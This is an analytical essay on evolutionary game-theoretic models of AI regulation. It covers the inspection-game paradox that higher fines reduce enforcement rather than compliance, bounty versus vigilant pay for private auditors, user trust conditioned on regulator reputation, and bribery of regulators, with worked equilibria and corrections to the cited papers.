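| Under 2/3 | Over 1/3 | Developers turn SAFE, and enforcement continues to grow |
| Over 2/3 | Over 1/3 | Compliance still rises, but regulators find too few violators and stop enforcing |
| Over 2/3 | Under 1/3 | Developers turn UNSAFE again, and the cycle restarts |

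Alalawi and colleagues describe the same sequence. Enforcement reduces the number of violators, and with it the income that made enforcement worthwhile.

### The balance point

The preprint suggests simplifying the equations by setting x to 1. Carrying this through, which the preprint doesn't do, gives the levels around which the cycle turns. Regulators are indifferent when (1 − y)(b_fo − v) equals c_R, and developers are indifferent when uz equals c_P. The balance point is therefore

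y* = 1 − c_R/(b_fo − v) and z* = c_P/u

or two thirds SAFE and one third enforcing at the values above.

These are also the long-run averages. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio of SAFE to UNSAFE developers changes at the rate uz − c_P. Over one complete cycle that ratio comes back to where it began, so uz − c_P must average zero, and z must average c_P/u. The same argument for regulators fixes the average of y. Changing one value at a time gives:

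| Change | Average compliance | Average enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% |
| Fine doubled | 67% | 17% |
| Cost of playing SAFE halved | 67% | 17% |
| Cost of enforcing halved | 83% | 33% |
| Net reward (b_fo − v) doubled | 83% | 33% |

Doubling the fine halves enforcement and leaves average compliance unchanged. Developers comply more at first, but regulators then find fewer violations and enforce less, until violating is as attractive as before. Lowering the cost of safety leaves average compliance unchanged for the same reason. Average compliance rises only if enforcement costs regulators less or rewards them more.

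A higher fine is still useful because it achieves the same average compliance with half the inspections. To raise compliance, a government would have to spend some of that saving on making regulators more willing to enforce.

### Closed loops, not a limit cycle

Alalawi and colleagues call the cycle a "stable limit cycle". A limit cycle is a particular loop that draws in the paths around it, so the system returns to it after a disturbance. The two-population equations don't have one. Along every path, the quantity

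(b_fo − v)[y* ln y + (1 − y*) ln(1 − y)] + u[z* ln z + (1 − z*) ln(1 − z)]

stays constant, which can be checked by differentiating it. Each starting point therefore has its own closed loop around the balance point. Solving for the ends of the loops gives:

| Start (SAFE, enforcing) | Fine | Compliance ranges over | Enforcement ranges over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1.5 | 43–86% | 14–57% |
| 90%, 10% | 1.5 | 24–95% | 5–76% |
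| 50%, 50% | 3 | 19–97% | 1–52% |

Average compliance is 67% in every row, but doubling the fine from the same even start makes the swings much wider, because the start is now further from the balance point. If damage grows faster than the number of violators, the higher fine increases the damage here even though average compliance is unchanged.

After a shock such as a scandal or a budget cut, a system with a limit cycle eventually returns to that cycle, whereas a system with closed loops moves to a new loop and stays there until the next shock. Closed loops are fragile, though. For example, if developers and regulators occasionally switch strategy at random, the loops turn into spirals that shrink towards a resting point.

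The preprint also contains a sign error that affects its policy implications. For the case where unsafe AI harms users, it lists as stable a state in which all users adopt, all developers are SAFE and no regulator enforces. This would mean that safety could last without enforcement. But a developer that switched to UNSAFE in that state would save c_P and risk no fine, so others would copy it. Alalawi and colleagues correctly class the same state as unstable when unsafe AI still benefits users. It is also unstable when unsafe AI harms them, because a developer's payoff doesn't depend on ε.

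Compliance without enforcement can look permanent in a simulation. In one run, the population reaches full adoption, compliance and enforcement, and then regulators stop enforcing while developers stay SAFE. Under the replicator equation, violations then return very slowly because there are hardly any violators left to copy.

### Whether users stay

Setting x to 1 assumes that users keep adopting through the bad phases of the cycle. They do if ε is positive, because adopting then always benefits them. If ε is negative, meaning that unsafe AI harms them, adopting benefits them only while y + ε(1 − y) is above zero. At ε = −1, this requires more than half of developers to be SAFE.

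Because compliance averages y* over a cycle, full adoption can last only if y* + ε(1 − y*) is positive. If two thirds of developers are SAFE on average, ε must be above −2, so users will keep adopting throughout the cycle if an unsafe system harms them less than twice as much as a safe one benefits them. Paying the regulator more or lowering its costs widens that margin by raising y*, but increasing the fine does not widen it.

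Adoption can collapse even above −2. At ε = −1 there is another balance point, with two thirds of users adopting, half of developers SAFE and half of regulators enforcing. (The preprint's formula omits c_R and would put enforcement at a quarter.) This point is unstable, so small differences in the starting shares can determine the outcome. In several of the preprint's runs, users never came to trust AI. Regulators then had nothing to catch, developers ignored safety, and adoption, compliance and enforcement all ended at zero.

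### The inspection game

The game between developers and regulators is a version of the inspection game, which is much older than the AI models. In its standard form, a citizen gains g from a crime and loses p if an inspector catches it, and the inspector pays k to inspect and receives r for a successful detection. The punishment exceeds the gain from crime, and the reward exceeds the cost of inspecting. In the AI game, g corresponds to c_P, p to u, k to c_R and r to b_fo − v.

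No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the citizen obeys, and if the citizen obeys, the inspector is better off not inspecting. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random, so some violation and some inspection always remain. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the equilibrium rates as k/r for crime and g/p for inspection. The crime rate does not depend on the punishment p, just as y* does not depend on u.

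*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) made this result well known among political scientists. Deciding whether to go out without an umbrella is a problem of probability, because the weather doesn't react to the decision. Police do react to how drivers behave, and Tsebelis called the mistake of treating this second kind of problem like the first the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. He argued that in a game like this, changing one player's payoffs changes only the other player's behaviour. He stated the consequence for criminal law in a later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

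Critics asked whether a single encounter between two players is an adequate model of crime. Many also doubted the prediction that heavier punishment leads to less inspection, as *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (2013) notes. Another difficulty with the classical argument is that citizens at equilibrium are indifferent between obeying and offending, so they have no reason to offend at exactly the rate that keeps inspectors indifferent too.

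When developers and regulators copy whoever earns more, their compliance and enforcement rates never settle at the equilibrium, but the averages over a cycle are the rates that Tsebelis's argument requires. His result therefore doesn't depend on highly rational players, though it does require that regulators adjust to developers and that the populations are large and well mixed.

*Understanding recurrent crime* places criminals, ordinary people and punishing inspectors in a spatial model, where they interact with their neighbours. For low and moderate parameter values, the three types displace one another in turn and crime keeps recurring. The level of crime also differs markedly from that in the well-mixed game.

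Population size also matters, as the title of the 2025 paper on finite populations indicates. Its effect in the AI game can be calculated with the fixation probabilities used throughout this literature. The example here assumes 100 developers, 100 regulators, a selection strength of 0.1, very rare exploration and users who always adopt. At the preprint's values, developers are SAFE about 66% of the time, almost the same as before. But a fine of 3 raises this to 73%, and a fine of 15 raises it to 78%.

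In this version each population is uniform most of the time, and the cycle passes through four states. A higher fine shortens only the state where all regulators enforce and all developers are still UNSAFE, because developers then turn SAFE sooner. It doesn't change how long regulators take to stop enforcing, how long developers then take to turn UNSAFE, or how long regulators take to start enforcing again, so even a very large fine leaves developers UNSAFE more than a fifth of the time. The paradox is weaker in small populations, but the regulators' incentives still limit how much a higher fine can reduce UNSAFE behaviour.

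### When a higher fine does raise compliance

Raising the fine can also increase compliance in the large-population model if the fine starts below c_P. A fine that low can't deter anyone, even when enforcement is certain. Raising it past c_P lifts average compliance from zero to two thirds at the preprint's values, but further increases don't raise average compliance.

The paradox also disappears if the regulator can't relax. Suppose that a law requires it to act in a fixed share of cases. Playing SAFE then pays when

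u > c_P / (share of cases in which it acts)

If the regulator acts in 20% of cases, the fine must be more than five times the cost of safety to make SAFE worthwhile, and at 10% it must be more than ten times. When developers' costs differ, a higher fine makes SAFE worthwhile for more of them. For example, if c_P is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the regulator acts in 20% of cases, a fine of 1.5 makes SAFE worthwhile for 30% of developers, and a fine of 3 does so for 60%. Most everyday arguments for tougher penalties rely on this calculation, and Tsebelis would object only to the assumption that the enforcement rate stays fixed as the fine rises.

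A regulator might choose such a rate itself if it moves first by announcing a rate that developers believe it will keep. At a fine of 1.5, acting in just over a third of cases makes every developer SAFE and costs the regulator about 0.17 per encounter. At a fine of 15, acting in one case in thirty is enough and costs about 0.017. With a higher fine, the regulator can therefore guarantee full compliance at little cost, and it will find this worthwhile if it cares even slightly about the harm from violations.

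The reward for catching violators can make a regulator prefer violations to compliance. A regulator that moves first and earns 1.5 net of v for each catch does better by acting in slightly under a third of cases. All developers then play UNSAFE, and the regulator gains about 0.33 per encounter from catching some of them, whereas it would lose 0.17 under full compliance. It will choose compliance only if it values the harm from each violation at more than 0.5. Without the reward, any harm above 0.17 would be enough.

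Once every developer is SAFE, each inspection costs c_R and finds no violations, so a regulator free to break its promise would stop inspecting. Developers will believe the promised inspection rate only if something binds the regulator to it, such as a statutory inspection schedule or a budget it can spend only on inspections.

Regulators may also be free to relax but slow to do it. Let both populations start at the balance point and then double the fine to 3. Extending the calculation of the loops to slower regulators gives:

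| How fast regulators copy one another | Compliance rises to | Then falls to | Average over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as developers | 87% | 40% | 67% |
| A tenth as fast | 99.8% | 5% | 67% |

With slow regulators, the higher fine brings nearly full compliance, and the improvement lasts longer. The relapse is also deeper, because regulators are just as slow to resume enforcement once violations return. Long-run average compliance stays at two thirds. Someone who measured compliance only in the years just after the increase would see a real improvement but miss the relapse.

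### A regulator that loses by doing nothing

A fine can have a very different effect in a similar model. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also models three populations: a government regulator, AI companies that produce true or false information, and users who choose whether to adopt it. Under regulation, a truthful company receives a reward F, and an untruthful one pays a fine of αF.

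The government's gain from regulating is

(share of truthful companies × share of users who adopt × R₂) + B_g + D_g − C₃

B_g is the benefit the government gets from supervising companies, D_g is the loss it suffers if it doesn't, and C₃ is the cost of regulating. R₂ is a return it collects when users adopt true information under regulation. If B_g + D_g exceeds C₃, the government regulates regardless of what companies do.

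In this expression, regulation doesn't become less attractive as companies improve. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, the regulator loses its reward when companies comply, whereas here truthful companies bring the government R₂ as well. The inspection game's cycle therefore can't start, and the fine can deter companies from being untruthful.

In Li and colleagues' simulations, the outcome depends on how large the fine is relative to the reward. They start the model from 64 different mixtures of strategies, with B_g + D_g at 11 and C₃ at 9, so the government always does better by regulating. Producing true information costs a company 10. When the fine equals the reward, a truthful company gains at most 4 from the two together, and all 64 runs end with companies producing false information and users ignoring it. When the fine is ten times the reward, the gain is at least 11, and all 64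 runs end with companies producing true information, users adopting it and the government regulating.

Li and colleagues conclude that punishment alone isn't enough, and that rewards, penalties, companies' reputations and users' incentives must together pass certain thresholds. This holds for the companies in their model, but the model makes regulating easier for the government than it would be in practice, because the government neither pays the rewards nor bears any extra cost for punishing. If C₃ is larger than B_g + D_g but smaller than B_g + D_g + R₂, the government regulates only if enough companies are already truthful and enough users adopt, so good enforcement can sustain itself but can't begin without them.

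The most important assumption is that a government that doesn't regulate suffers the full loss D_g even when every company is truthful, although Li and colleagues describe D_g as the loss from spreading misinformation and declining public trust. B_g doesn't depend on companies' behaviour either. In their example of a successful system, B_g is 6, D_g is 5, R₂ is 4 and C₃ is 10. If B_g and D_g instead fell from these values in proportion to the drop in false information in circulation, and all users adopted, the government would stop regulating once more than one company in seven was truthful.

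## Paying and rating regulators so that they enforce

A regulator that is paid only for catching violators loses its income once developers comply, so it stops enforcing and violations return. Bova and colleagues looked for a way to pay regulators that avoids this problem. They start from regulatory markets, a scheme that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. Under this scheme, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators to check that AI companies meet them, and every company must hire one. Bova and colleagues call these private regulators auditors in the published version of their paper.

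### Good and bad auditors

A high-quality auditor pays for the tools and staff needed to examine the newest systems, and it detects an UNSAFE company with probability p_h. A low-quality auditor doesn't make this investment, and its detection probability is p_l, which is zero in the main results. Companies' fees don't cover the extra expense, so a high-quality auditor makes a net profit of r_h = −1 and a low-quality one makes r_l = 0. The government can't tell them apart in advance, and if it pays both the same amount, low-quality auditors still make 1 more than high-quality ones.

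Companies see their auditor's quality before they decide how to behave. A company can be always SAFE, always UNSAFE, or conditional, meaning SAFE only under a high-quality auditor. An auditor that catches an UNSAFE company slows it to a fraction φ of the safe speed. At φ = 0.5, the caught company still beats a SAFE rival to the prize one time in three.

With s = 1.5, a disaster risk of 0.6, p_h = 0.6 and a prize worth 100 per round, a company earns:

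| Auditor | Company plays | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality | SAFE | 49 | −1 |
| Low-quality | UNSAFE | 60 | 30 |
| High-quality | SAFE | 49 | 39 |
| High-quality | UNSAFE | 44 | 25 |

(These figures leave out ordinary revenue, as Bova and colleagues do, and restore a factor of s that seems to be missing from one cell of their payoff table.)

A company earns more by playing UNSAFE under a low-quality auditor, whatever its rival does, and by playing SAFE under a high-quality one. The auditor's choice therefore determines how companies behave.

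How far this deterrence reaches depends on the detection rate. For a large prize and φ = 0.5, the payoffs give a compact condition. Imitation under a high-quality auditor favours SAFE when

p_r > 1 − k/s, with k = (3 − p_h)(1 + p_h) / [3(3 + p_h)(1 − p_h)]

Without detection, k is 1/3, which gives the old threshold of 1 − 1/(3s). When k is 1, companies become SAFE exactly when they jointly earn more by being SAFE.

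| Detection rate | Threshold at s = 1.5 | Threshold at s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | any risk | 0.42 |
| Companies jointly better off SAFE above | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Solving k = 1 gives a detection rate of √7 − 2, or about 0.65, whatever the speed advantage. Bova and colleagues put the best rate at around 0.6. They acknowledge that nobody knows what rate real auditors would reach, and they expect high rates to be hard to achieve for flaws in new technology. If the rate turned out to be too high, they would reduce the penalties or audit less often.

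### Paying per violation or paying unless one slips through

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to use its budget of g per company. Under a bounty, an auditor receives g for each UNSAFE company it catches. (The published version calls this an adversarial incentive.) Under vigilant pay, every auditor receives g, but the government takes it back if it discovers that the auditor missed an UNSAFE company. At p_h = 0.6 and g = 1.2, auditors earn:

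| Companies are | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always UNSAFE | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The result depends on the row for conditional companies. There, a high-quality auditor has only SAFE clients, so it never collects a bounty and earns r_h. A low-quality auditor has UNSAFE clients and earns r_l + g × p_l. No bounty is large enough to make the high-quality auditor earn more, and if low-quality auditors catch anyone at all, a larger bounty widens the gap. At p_l = 0.3 and a bounty of 10, the low-quality auditor earns 3 and the high-quality one still earns −1.

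Under vigilant pay, the high-quality auditor earns r_h + g. The low-quality auditor keeps its pay only if it catches both of the companies in the race, which happens with probability p_l², so it earns r_l + g × p_l². Quality therefore pays when

r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

or, after rearranging,

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

With r_l − r_h = 1 and p_l = 0, this condition becomes g > 1, so the government only has to cover the gap in profit between good and bad auditing. If low-quality auditors caught half of all violators, the threshold would rise to 1.33, because they would more often keep pay they hadn't earned.

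Bova and colleagues think it is a mistake to favor bounties because they save the government money once companies comply. The government wants auditors to deter violations, so it has to fund them even when nobody is violating. Bova and colleagues compare auditors on bounties to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8, which overlooked new risks while giving an impression of safety. They add that bounties would tempt auditors to invent or exaggerate violations when companies behave well, and would set auditors against the people inside AI companies who care about safety.

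A ratings system can have the same fault. If auditors earn good ratings and future contracts by reporting many violations, the ratings work as a bounty. Bug bounties are different because the company offers the reward, usually isn't punished when someone finds a flaw, and pays more to researchers who find more. But Bova and colleagues warn that bug bounties would become the harmful kind if a regulator began punishing companies based on the results.

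### How much safety vigilant pay buys

At g = 1.2 in the dilemma zone, Bova and colleagues report that under bounties no auditor invests in quality and companies behave as if there were no auditors. Under vigilant pay, many auditors invest, but not all. The model has only six uniform states (two kinds of auditor and three kinds of company), so the shares of time follow from its formulas with little work. At a disaster risk of 0.6 and s = 1.5, companies act UNSAFE for this share of the time:

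| Pay scheme | Auditors' strength of selection 0.02 | Auditors' strength of selection 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 1.2 | 69% | almost 100% |
| Bounty of 3 | 64% | 94% |
| Vigilant pay of 1.2 | 55% | 39% |
| Vigilant pay of 3 | 30% | 13% |

The left column uses the strength of selection that Bova and colleagues state, which is 0.02 for both companies and auditors. At that strength, auditors barely respond to small differences in pay. An auditor copies another that earns 1 unit more with a probability of 50.5%. Companies respond much more because their payoffs differ by tens of units. Bounties fail as clearly as Bova and colleagues describe only if auditors respond far more strongly to each unit of pay, as in the right column. Vigilant pay does better in both columns, though the size of its lead is less robust.

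Even with responsive auditors, paying auditors 1.2 for vigilance leaves companies UNSAFE more than a third of the time. The lapse begins among high-quality auditors, where a company that is always SAFE earns exactly what a conditional one does. Unconditional safety can therefore take over by chance, which happens once in 50 attempts. Auditors then keep their pay whatever they do, so low quality spreads and companies go back to skipping precautions.

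The outcome depends on how they go back. If their behaviour is conditional, low-quality auditors lose their pay and quality soon returns. If they are always UNSAFE, a high-quality auditor can't deter them, catches both only 36% of the time and earns less than a low-quality one. Auditing then stays poor until conditional behaviour returns, again by chance. Because good and bad periods both end by chance, the industry spends a good deal of time in each.

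A government can shorten the bad periods by paying more. Once g exceeds 1/p_h² (2.78 here), a high-quality auditor does better even when every company is UNSAFE, and the share of UNSAFE time falls to 13% in the right column. But auditors then also keep working in races where the companies jointly earn more from taking risks. Bova and colleagues therefore advise setting g only a little above the minimum, unless harm to outsiders is large.

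That advice depends on the assumed mix of races. The search for the best combination of pay and detection gives equal weight to every disaster risk from 0 to 1 and every speed advantage from 1 to 5. About 60% of those races fall in the innovation zone and 27% in the dilemma zone, so the weighting favours light auditing before any evidence about AI is considered.

Paying auditors has less benefit when there are only 10 AI companies, probably because chance plays a larger part in a small population. It may therefore help less in advanced AI, where few companies compete. Having only 10 auditors makes no difference to the results.

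### Who checks the auditors

Vigilant pay works only if the government finds out what auditors missed. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. Suppose instead that a missed violation comes to light with probability m. A low-quality auditor then loses its pay only in those cases, and the condition becomes

g > (r_l − r_h) / [m × (1 − p_l²)]

With p_l = 0, the government must pay more than 2 if half of the missed violations come to light, and more than 10 if a tenth do. If none do (m = 0), vigilant pay is a flat payment and has no effect.

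Bova and colleagues expect the government to learn of failures by monitoring AI incidents, which is easiest when harms are frequent and visible. If a violation is revealed only by a rare disaster, m is tiny and no affordable payment would be enough. The government then needs its own access to the companies and its own experts. Both are expensive, and private auditors might have seemed to make them unnecessary. Bova and colleagues say that regulatory markets complement government monitoring and can't replace it.

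This gives the government the same motivation problem that the regulator had. When all auditors are good, a government that checks on them finds nothing wrong, just as a regulator finds nothing wrong among SAFE developers. The government would be tempted to cut the checks, and auditors would learn that they no longer lose anything by missing a violation. The model doesn't include this temptation because the government isn't a player in it.

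Auditors might also refuse the deal. Bova and colleagues concede that a firm would be wary of a business in which one missed violation can wipe out its revenue, so the government may have to pay auditors simply to take part. And since companies choose their auditor, they may pay more to one that they expect to be kind to them. (The model leaves out outright collusion.)

### Compared with a government that inspects directly

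Bova and colleagues also model a government regulator that inspects every company itself, without auditors. It has the same detection rate of 0.6 and never relaxes. They find that it reduces risk more than the auditing market does and eliminates the dilemma zone. With the missing factor restored to the payoffs, a narrow part of the zone would remain at s = 1.5, for disaster risks between 0.33 and 0.41. Raising the detection rate to 0.65 would eliminate it.

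The government does worse in the innovation zone. For example, at s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.2, two UNSAFE companies each earn 60 per round without inspection and about 44 with it. Inspection cuts their earnings by about a quarter, but they still don't switch to SAFE, because the risk is too low for the threat to outweigh the prize. The companies it catches do have to start taking precautions, though.

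Auditors on vigilant pay of 1.2 would drop out of the same race. They can't deter the companies and often fail to catch both, so the government keeps taking back their pay, and low-quality auditing wins out. Auditing therefore persists only where it changes behaviour. Bova and colleagues regard this ability to fail as the market's main advantage over direct regulation, given how little anyone knows about the risks.

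This property is clever, but it doesn't account for harm to outsiders. Auditors give up where companies are hard to deter, and companies are hard to deter when violating is very profitable, regardless of what a disaster would do to everyone else. If the harm to outsiders equals a SAFE company's share of the prize, society as a whole gains from safety at s = 1.5 once the risk exceeds 0.20. But when the risk is between 0.20 and 0.41, high-quality auditors can't make companies SAFE, so they leave if their pay is modest.

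The comparison also assumes that the government and private auditors have the same detection rate, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Competition may push private auditors to invent better tests, while a government can demand access and doesn't depend on its clients for fees. If the government's detection rate were only 0.4 and the auditors' were 0.6, the government's threshold at s = 1.5 would be 0.60, and much of the dilemma zone would remain. If the government had the higher rate, its lead in safety would grow, along with its over-regulation. Bova and colleagues have no data on either rate. They also assume that the government inspects without needing an incentive, whereas the auditors have to earn their income, so part of the government's better safety record comes from the model's assumptions.

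### Users who adopt only under a good regulator

A regulator might also enforce because its own income depends on being trusted. Alalawi and colleagues add this incentive to their model of users, developers and regulators. In the basic version, regulators receive their funding, b_R, from every adoption whether they enforce or not. In the new version, each regulator's reputation is public before the game. A user either refuses AI or adopts it conditionally, only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing.

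With x as the share of conditional users, y the share of developers who are SAFE and z the share of regulators who enforce, the gains are:

| Choice | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|
| User adopts under a good regulator | b_U × z × [y + ε(1 − y)] |
| Developer plays SAFE | −c_P + uxz |
| Regulator enforces | −c_R + b_R × x + (b_fo − v) × x(1 − y) |

The new term is b_R × x. A regulator that stops enforcing now loses its users and the funding that comes with them.

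Alalawi and colleagues skip the stability analysis for this version, but the table supplies it. Start with every user conditional, every developer SAFE and every regulator enforcing. A user who refuses AI loses b_U. A developer that turns UNSAFE saves c_P and pays the fine u. A regulator that stops enforcing saves c_R and loses b_R. Nobody who deviates does better, so nobody copies them, provided that

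b_R > c_R and u > c_P

No reward for catching violators appears in either condition. Enforcement pays in a fully compliant industry, which is where a bounty fails.

Getting there is another matter. If no regulator enforces, conditional users never adopt anything and earn the same as users who refuse. Trust then has no advantage and doesn't spread, so the replicator equation lets a state without trust, safety or enforcement persist. A regulator gains by enforcing among UNSAFE developers only if

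x > c_R / (b_R + b_fo − v)

At the values Alalawi and colleagues use for low-cost regulation (b_R = 4, c_R = 0.5, v = 0.5), and without any reward, a regulator gains by starting to enforce only if more than one user in seven is ready to adopt under a good regulator. Below that share, too few users respond for the regulator to earn enough from the change.

Finite populations escape this trap by chance. Alalawi and colleagues simulate 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators with a selection strength of 0.1. When c_R is 0.5, conditional trust leads to adoption, enforcement and SAFE development at every level of reward, whether unsafe AI still benefits users or harms them. By the same formulas, at ε = −1 and with no reward, the populations spend more than 99% of their time in that state. While all regulators are bad, conditional users and refusers earn the same, so a single conditional user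 has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over the user population. Good regulators that appear after that find users ready to adopt. In the version without conditional users, users never come to trust AI if unsafe AI harms them.

When regulation is expensive (c_R = 5), enforcement costs more than the 4 that a regulator receives, so full compliance is no longer stable. A reward for catching violators makes enforcement worthwhile again while developers are UNSAFE if it exceeds 1.5, compared with 5.5 when users adopt regardless. But the reward produces the familiar cycle, and only when unsafe AI still benefits users somewhat. Alalawi and colleagues find that trust, safety and enforcement never emerge if unsafe AI harms users.

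Conditional users can also lose out when regulation is this costly. If unsafe AI is worth half as much to users as safe AI, unconditional adopters still gain 2 from every system, while conditional users gain nothing because the good regulators they wait for never appear. Alalawi and colleagues observe less adoption in this case.

### How many users have to pay attention

The model leaves out the most common sort of user, who adopts without looking up the regulator. In a fully compliant industry, such a user earns exactly as much as a conditional one, so unconditional trust can spread by chance. Regulators would then keep part of their funding even if they stopped enforcing. Enforcement survives as long as the conditional users alone are worth more than it costs:

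share of conditional users > c_R / b_R

That share is one in eight at the values for cheap regulation, and three in four if enforcement costs 3. A minority of conditional users can therefore protect everyone else, but only if the cost of enforcement is low. If looking up a regulator's record takes any effort, unconditional users do slightly better than conditional ones, and the conditional share shrinks steadily until it is too small to make regulators enforce. Conditional users are like peer punishers, in that everyone else free rides on their effort.

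*Trust or Check?* models how the attention needed for checking affects trust between users and AI creators who meet repeatedly. It defines trust as checking a partner's behaviour less often. In the model, monitoring that takes little attention is important both for giving creators a reason to be trustworthy and for letting users trust the right amount. Users also need to keep checking at least occasionally, because creators who expect no checks can shift more and more risk onto them.

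A rough calculation shows that in a repeated relationship, occasional checks can deter a developer from skipping precautions. Suppose the developer earns 4 from a sale if it skips precautions and 3.5 if it takes them, and a user who discovers that it skipped them leaves for good. If that user would have made ten more purchases, at a profit of 3.5 each, the developer risks 35 to save 0.5. Checking one sale in 70 is enough to deter it. But users could easily stop checking altogether, which would remove the deterrent, because checking so rarely takes barely more effort than not checking at all.

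Most people can't test an AI system themselves, even once in 70 times, so somebody has to do it for them. *Media and responsible AI governance* assigns this job to journalists and commentators, the fourth population in its model. They can inform users about regulators, which gives users the reputation information they need to trust conditionally. They can also investigate developers directly and act as a soft regulator where no official one exists. Good reporting is costly, so effective governance in this model depends on giving commentators enough incentive to produce it.

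The soft regulator's power comes from lost sales. If an investigation exposes an UNSAFE developer with probability q and every user heeds the report, the developer expects to lose q × b_P. At b_P = 4 and c_P = 0.5, SAFE is the more profitable choice when q is above one in eight, even without a fine. A newspaper that makes its money from scandals is in effect paid a bounty, so it has good reason to investigate a reckless industry but little reason to keep checking a careful one. If readers subscribed for reliable ratings, including favourable ones, its income would be closer to vigilant pay.

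For official regulators, Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to register their models, so that users can match each evaluation to a system. They also want regulators to publish their planned tests in advance and later report how they handled surprises. Both measures would let outsiders judge how thorough a regulator is without counting its fines. They think this would especially help large businesses that pass AI systems on to many customers, which may be the realistic version of the conditional user.

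### Letting developers see the effort first

Vigilant pay depends on the order of moves as much as on the money. Companies in the auditing model see their auditor's quality before they choose. If they had to choose without seeing it, an auditor could no longer change its clients' behaviour by investing, and would compare its earnings against whatever they were already doing. The auditors' payoffs then give quite different outcomes:

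| Pay scheme | Companies see quality first | Companies choose without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 1.2 | Low quality, UNSAFE | Low quality, UNSAFE |
| Bounty of 3 | Low quality, UNSAFE | Cycle |
| Vigilant pay of 1.2 | High quality, SAFE | Low quality, UNSAFE |
| Vigilant pay of 3 | High quality, SAFE | Cycle |

(The column for visible quality shows what auditors would do if they anticipated the companies' response. With imitation and chance, vigilant pay still has the lapses described earlier.)

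When quality is invisible, high-quality auditors earn 1 less than low-quality ones among SAFE companies under either scheme, because both receive the same payment but only the high-quality ones bear the extra expense. Pay of 3 restores their incentive once violations are common, which produces the cycle of the inspection game. Visible quality breaks this cycle under vigilant pay, because an auditor that cuts back loses its pay when its clients turn UNSAFE. Under a bounty, visible quality instead discourages auditors from investing, because companies comply when they see that their auditor is high-quality, leaving it no violations to collect bounties on.

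A regulator's threat is believable when developers can see its effort before they act and the regulator loses something if they violate safety rules. Conditional trust meets the first requirement in another way, because users observe the regulator instead of developers, and the regulator keeps enforcing so that it doesn't lose those users.

In practice, developers can mostly see an auditor's capacity, such as how many specialists it employs, what computing power it has and which tests it has published. These are hard to undo quickly, which makes them useful as a commitment. But an auditor can own excellent tools and use them lazily, and a company that deals with it every month will find out before the government does. Capacity also becomes outdated because, as Bova and colleagues point out, new AI capabilities call for new detection methods. An auditor that invested heavily two years ago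 may now be low-quality without having cut anything.

Developers should know how good the auditing is but not which systems will be audited. A developer that can predict which systems an auditor will examine can be SAFE in those and UNSAFE in the rest, which is the conditional strategy on a smaller scale. An auditor can prevent this by publishing its rate and standard of testing and choosing at random which systems to test.

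## Bribery and capture of regulators

An auditor with excellent tools can work diligently, find a violation and then take a bribe to keep quiet about it. Paying the auditor to put in more effort doesn't solve this, because the auditor has already done the work of finding the violation.

Regulators can fail to enforce for different reasons. A regulator that shirks saves itself the cost of looking for violations. A corrupt regulator looks for them because it can demand bribes from developers to keep quiet. A captured regulator may punish every violation it finds, but the companies it regulates have shaped its rules, so some unsafe behaviour doesn't count as a violation.

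### When a bribe suits both sides

Suppose that a regulator has caught an UNSAFE developer and can impose a fine u, and the developer offers a bribe q instead. Let L be the regulator's expected loss from exposure, meaning the chance that the bribe comes to light times what the regulator would then lose. The regulator refuses if L exceeds q. The developer offers at most u, the penalty it avoids. A bribe can therefore suit both sides only if

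L < u

A higher fine raises the bribe a violator is willing to pay but doesn't change L, the regulator's expected loss from taking a bribe. If L is 2, no bribe benefits both sides when the fine is 1.5, but any bribe between 2 and 15 does when the fine is 15. L must exceed the fine to rule out bribery. If one bribe in ten is discovered, the regulator's loss from discovery must be more than 15 for a fine of 1.5 and more than 150 for a fine of 15.

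The developer still has to pay the bribe, so some deterrence remains. If it bargains the regulator down to the lowest acceptable amount, its penalty is either u or L, whichever is smaller. With a safety cost of 0.5 and L at 2, the regulator must act in these shares of cases to make SAFE worthwhile:

| Fine | If the regulator is honest | If it takes bribes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 33% (no bribe suits both sides) |
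| 3 | 17% | 25% |
| 15 | 3% | 25% |

Large fines can therefore replace frequent inspections only if L rises with them.

A reward for reporting violations also helps deter bribery, because a regulator that takes a bribe gives up the reward. In the simulations of Alalawi and colleagues, the fine and the reward net of punishment costs are both 1.5, so a developer would not gain by offering a bribe larger than the reward. If the government doubles the fine to 3 without raising the reward, and there is no risk of exposure, any bribe between 1.5 and 3 leaves both the developer and the regulator better off.

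Bribery would then raise average compliance in that model. If the two sides settle on a bribe of 2.25, the regulator gains more from catching a violator than it would from the official reward, so it inspects more often. The formulas for the cycle give average compliance of 78%, compared with 67% with honest regulators and the same fine. This result holds only because the model's fine doesn't make the unsafe system any safer. If honest enforcement would have forced the developer to fix or withdraw the system, a bribe leaves users exposed to it.

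*Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a model of tax evasion. In the model, corrupt regulators take over once bribes are large enough to make up for the risk of exposure. If bribes grow larger still, paying tax becomes cheaper than evading it, so corrupt regulators lose their bribe income and turn honest.

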